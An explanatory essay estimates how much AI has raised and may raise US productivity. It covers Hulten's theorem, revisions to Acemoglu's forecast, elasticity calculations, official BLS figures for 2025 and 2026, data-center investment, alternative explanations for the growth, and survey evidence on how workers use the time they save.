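Economists can estimate a technology's effect on national output before it shows up in national figures, by starting from the tasks it makes cheaper. The usual tool is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement,

growth in GDP ≈ (spending on the affected tasks ÷ GDP) × proportional fall in their cost

Suppose businesses in a country with a GDP of $1 trillion spend $20 billion a year answering customers' questions, and AI agents cut the cost of each answer by 10%. The gain is 2% × 10%, or 0.2% of GDP, which frees $2 billion of labor and materials for other uses. The formula doesn't include the number of messages the agents write. If they draft five replies for each one they send, the gain is still 0.2%, as long as the 10% saving already accounts for the cost of the extra drafts.

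The formula can leave out how firms rearrange their spending afterward because, in a competitive economy, another dollar spent on customer service already brings in about as much as another dollar spent elsewhere. Moving a few dollars around therefore hardly changes the total. The theorem describes the long run, after firms and workers have adjusted. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10% less productive. The theorem predicts a 2% loss of GDP, and the exact solution is a 2.2% loss.

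### Updating Acemoglu's forecast

In April 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to forecast what AI would add to American TFP over ten years. The answer was at most 0.71%, or 0.55% after an adjustment for tasks that are hard for AI to learn, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). The higher figure comes from multiplying four inputs:

19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to automate × 27% saving in labor cost × 57% labor's share of cost ≈ 0.7%

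Progress has overtaken at least two of these inputs. The 23% depends on what AI costs, and by Korinek and McKelvey's index the cost of an answer at a given benchmark score has been falling by 94% a year. The 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots, before agents could carry out whole tasks. The table keeps labor's share at 57% and changes the other inputs:

| | Tasks affected | Saving in labor cost | Gain in TFP |
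|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| All exposed tasks are profitable | 19.9% | 27% | 3.1% |
| The work also goes twice as fast | 19.9% | 50% | 5.7% |
| The work goes 2.75 times as fast | 19.9% | 64% | 7.2% |

The last row uses the average speed-up that Merali projects. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also published a forecast in 2024 using Acemoglu's formula, but their result was very different from his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the gap between the two forecasts to their inputs.

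The gain from AI use so far can also be calculated. In February 2026, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cited estimates that the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and that AI raises productivity by 15% to 30% in real workplaces. Multiplying 5.7% by those gains and by labor's share gives a TFP gain of 0.5% to 1%. AI use in mid-2025 was therefore already enough to produce roughly the gain Acemoglu had forecast for a decade, provided that people used the saved time well. If the share of hours has since doubled and the productivity gain has reached 50%, the TFP gain would be about 3%.

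The Economist estimated that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to growth in output per hour over the past year. It got this range by multiplying the 1.6-point rise in the share of hours by the same 15% to 30%. It called the result "almost certainly too generous", because some of the saved time goes to leisure or to low-quality work that others have to fix.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them in production. Acemoglu also told Fortune (2026) that widespread automation can still bring small gains if AI is only slightly better than the worker it replaces or costs a lot to integrate. Either would make the saving per task small, and the formula multiplies that saving by the share of tasks automated.

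### Where the formula breaks down

The theorem uses the share of spending before the change, so it is reliable only for small improvements. For large ones, it is also unclear whether to multiply that share by the gain in speed or by the saving in time. The choice matters little for a worker who becomes 10% faster, which saves 9% of the time on each task. But a worker who becomes 2.75 times as fast gains 175% in speed and saves 64% of the time. Merali's forecast is 20% because it uses the gain in speed, while the table above has 7.2% for the same speed-up because it uses the saving in time.

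The CES formula that Kwa used for researchers shows what the answer depends on. Let s be the share of costs that goes to labor on the affected tasks, which is 19.9% × 57%, or 11.3%. Let g be the factor by which those tasks speed up, and suppose people can move freely between tasks:

growth factor of output = [s·g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes g^s.

| Increase in output | 10% faster | 2.75 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
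|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.1% | 10% | 18% |
| σ = 1 | 1.1% | 12% | 30% |
| σ = 2 | 1.1% | 20% | 102% |

The elasticity, σ, hardly matters for a 10% speed-up, and the theorem gives the same 1.1%. But for a tenfold speed-up, the largest answer is almost six times the smallest. Merali's 20% is correct if σ is 2, which would mean that work AI has sped up can easily replace other work.

If tasks are complements, the least productive tasks limit output, and the tasks that AI speeds up take a shrinking share of spending. Assuming a constant share would therefore overstate the gain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth is slower because the tasks are complements and human labor improves slowly.

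New products cause an error in the other direction. Nobody spends money on a product that doesn't exist yet, so its share of GDP is zero and the formula gives it no weight. Acemoglu told Fortune that AI would do more for productivity by letting people do things they couldn't do before than by speeding up existing work. He gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. A forecast based on the tasks of 2005 would have left podcasts out, just as the CPI left out mobile phones.

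### Official figures for 2025 and 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Quarterly rates are volatile, and this one followed rates of 0.8% in the first quarter and 2.1% in the second. Third-quarter productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

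US labor productivity has grown faster since the end of 2019 than it did in the 2010s, but its growth is not unusual over a longer period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.1%, and growth was about 3¼% a year during the computer-era revival of 1995 to 2004.

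BLS publishes TFP only once a year. The latest release, Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), divides the growth in output per hour as follows:

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour (differs from the sum by rounding) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

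Total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell by almost half in a year when AI use was spreading quickly. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% in 2007–19.

Revisions to these figures can be as large as the AI effect economists are looking for. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of productivity growth for that quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported the first estimate for the year to that quarter. A month later, the bureau raised the yearly figure by 0.3 percentage points, about as much as The Economist estimates AI might have added in a year. The British estimate of 0.9% growth in public service productivity in 2025 is even less certain.

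### How AI investment enters GDP

A new data center adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a use for it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion for imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If construction takes 50 million hours of work by people who would otherwise have been unemployed, output per hour on the project is $80. If output per hour in the rest of the economy is also $80, the project raises GDP without changing productivity.

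Once the data center is running, its sales add to output with very few extra hours of work, so labor productivity rises. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if the data center earns more than the normal return on its cost, and falls if it is half empty.

The construction boom was large enough to distort national growth figures. The Economist reports an estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, that spending on data centers and related investment accounted for about 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Growth without AI would have been less than 90% lower, because some of the workers, electricity and money would have gone to other projects. A calculation that counts imported chips as investment without subtracting them as imports also makes AI's contribution look too large.

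### Five explanations for faster growth

Some of the acceleration may already be due to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month, and Reuters notes that higher productivity could explain the combination. But the timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. The averages since 2019 include several years before generative AI was common at work, and productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, although people used AI more in 2025.

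The Economist found that the gap between output growth and job growth was at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, notes that TFP growth slowed in 2025 and concludes that capital spending on equipment and software, including AI, drove the gains in output per hour. Capital contributed slightly more than TFP that year, 0.9 points against 0.8, but its contribution was down from 1.1 points, so it can't explain an acceleration in 2025. Capital also can't explain most of the improvement on 2007–19. Annual growth in output per hour has been about 0.6 points higher since that period, and growth in TFP, which excludes capital's contribution, has been 0.4 points higher.

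The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of investment, according to The Economist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also subtracts the contribution of capital, estimated a gain of 0.8% for 2025, so the choice of method probably affected the result more than AI did.

Business cycles affect productivity because firms don't hire and fire with every change in orders. When demand rises, a warehouse can ship more goods with the same staff, and output per hour goes up without any new technology. These gains disappear when demand falls, so if productivity held up during a slowdown, that would be good evidence against this explanation. For a quicker test, Brookings suggests checking whether productivity rises most in the industries where AI use is growing fastest.

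One rough test of AI's effect is to compare productivity growth across industries that use AI to different degrees. At the end of 2025, more than 35% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 10% to 15% in manufacturing and retail. In manufacturing, output per hour rose by 0.9% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for all businesses outside farming. This gap is consistent with an effect from AI, but manufacturing lagged long before AI agents existed, with productivity growing by only 0.1% a year between 2007 and 2019.

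Changes in the workforce can also raise average productivity. Stricter immigration policy has removed many workers from industries with low output per hour, such as farming and construction, and firms have cut temporary jobs. Suppose 90 workers each produce $60 an hour and 10 produce $20, for an average of $56. If five of the lower group leave, the average rises 3.4% to $57.89, although nobody has become more productive. BLS's adjustment for workers' age, education and sex would catch part of this effect. The adjustment added only 0.1 points more in 2025 than in 2024, so the effect on the official data was probably small, unless the workers who left differed from the rest mostly in ways the adjustment doesn't cover.

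Hours worked may also be undercounted. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the benchmark data exclude unauthorized immigrants who are still working. If their output is in GDP but their hours are missing, productivity looks too high. Measured productivity has already risen once because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked, for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, and left output unchanged.

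Finally, the statistics may miss some gains. Brookings lists three possible reasons: unrecorded investment (the J-curve), price indexes that miss improvements in software, and free services. *Dark Output Is Distorting AI Economics* (Tsipursky, 2026) adds work that firms now do themselves, such as an analysis they would otherwise pay a consultant to do.

When a company replaces a purchased service with cheaper AI use, the saving appears in national productivity figures even though the original transaction disappears. If a manufacturer replaces a $50,000 consulting contract with $100 of AI use, the consulting firm's value added falls by $50,000, the manufacturer's rises by $49,900 and the AI provider's rises by at most $100. GDP is about the same but takes fewer hours to produce, so output per hour rises. If the consultants find other work, GDP rises too. The figures miss benefits to households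 and extra work that makes a product better without changing its price.

The benefits to households are growing, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the consumer surplus from AI tools grew by about $67 billion in the year to July 2026. Adding all of that to GDP would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

In the debate about the productivity slowdown after 2004, one of Syverson's tests was that if a lot of output went uncounted, workers' pay should have risen relative to measured output. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labor's share of output was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The test is weaker for AI than for earlier digital services, because chips do much of the work and an AI company can give away a lot of output with few employees.

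On this evidence, AI has probably added a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth in output per hour, and other causes account for most of the improvement since 2019. That could change quickly. The detailed figures cover 2025, when firms used much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

### What workers do with the time they save

A 2026 survey of Korean workers suggests that time saved with AI often doesn't turn into more output, contrary to the assumption behind task-based estimates. Tsipursky reports that 51.8% of the workers used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. The researchers concluded that many had spent the saved time on leisure during working hours.

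Suppose a clerk finishes 40 hours of work in 38.5. Processing more forms in the remaining time raises output per hour by about 4%. Going home early also raises it by about 4%, because hours worked fall. Staying and reading the news makes the clerk better off but doesn't change measured productivity. Employees who expect to be given more work if they finish early have good reason to choose the last option and not mention it. The survey relies on workers' own reports of their time and output, and METR's trials showed that such reports can be badly wrong.

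The Economist reports that nine in ten senior executives surveyed by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity from AI. The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly 90% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, but only 39% reported any effect on company-wide operating profit.

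Adoption figures are a poor guide to effects of this size because they count light users the same as heavy users. Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues estimated that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The Census Bureau put adoption among businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

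Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could exaggerate AI's effect on productivity. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence from several countries that adopters tend to be large firms that were already productive. Suppose adopters produced $80 an hour before AI and now produce $84, while other firms went from $60 to $61.50. Adopters are now 37% more productive than other firms, but they were 33% more productive before AI, and their productivity grew only 2.5 percentage points more. Even that difference could have other causes, such as better managers.

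Cho and colleagues argue that a firm's organization determines how much of AI's potential benefit it gets. Their model multiplies that benefit by two factors between 0 and 1. The first is lower when layers of management separate the AI specialists from the people who do the work, and the second is lower when only some employees have a reason to use AI well. If each factor is 0.7, the firm gets only about half of the potential benefit of its AI expertise. The model offers a reason good tools could disappoint, but the paper doesn't estimate either factor or show how often this happens.

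The best evidence from inside a firm is a study of 5,172 human customer-support agents. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and by up to about 36% for the least skilled. If the same number of customers need help, the 15% gain lets the firm cut its support hours by 13% or answer customers sooner with the same staff. Sales might not change in either case, so a study that measured only sales could miss the gain. A study that also used payroll records would detect the cut in hours but not the shorter wait.
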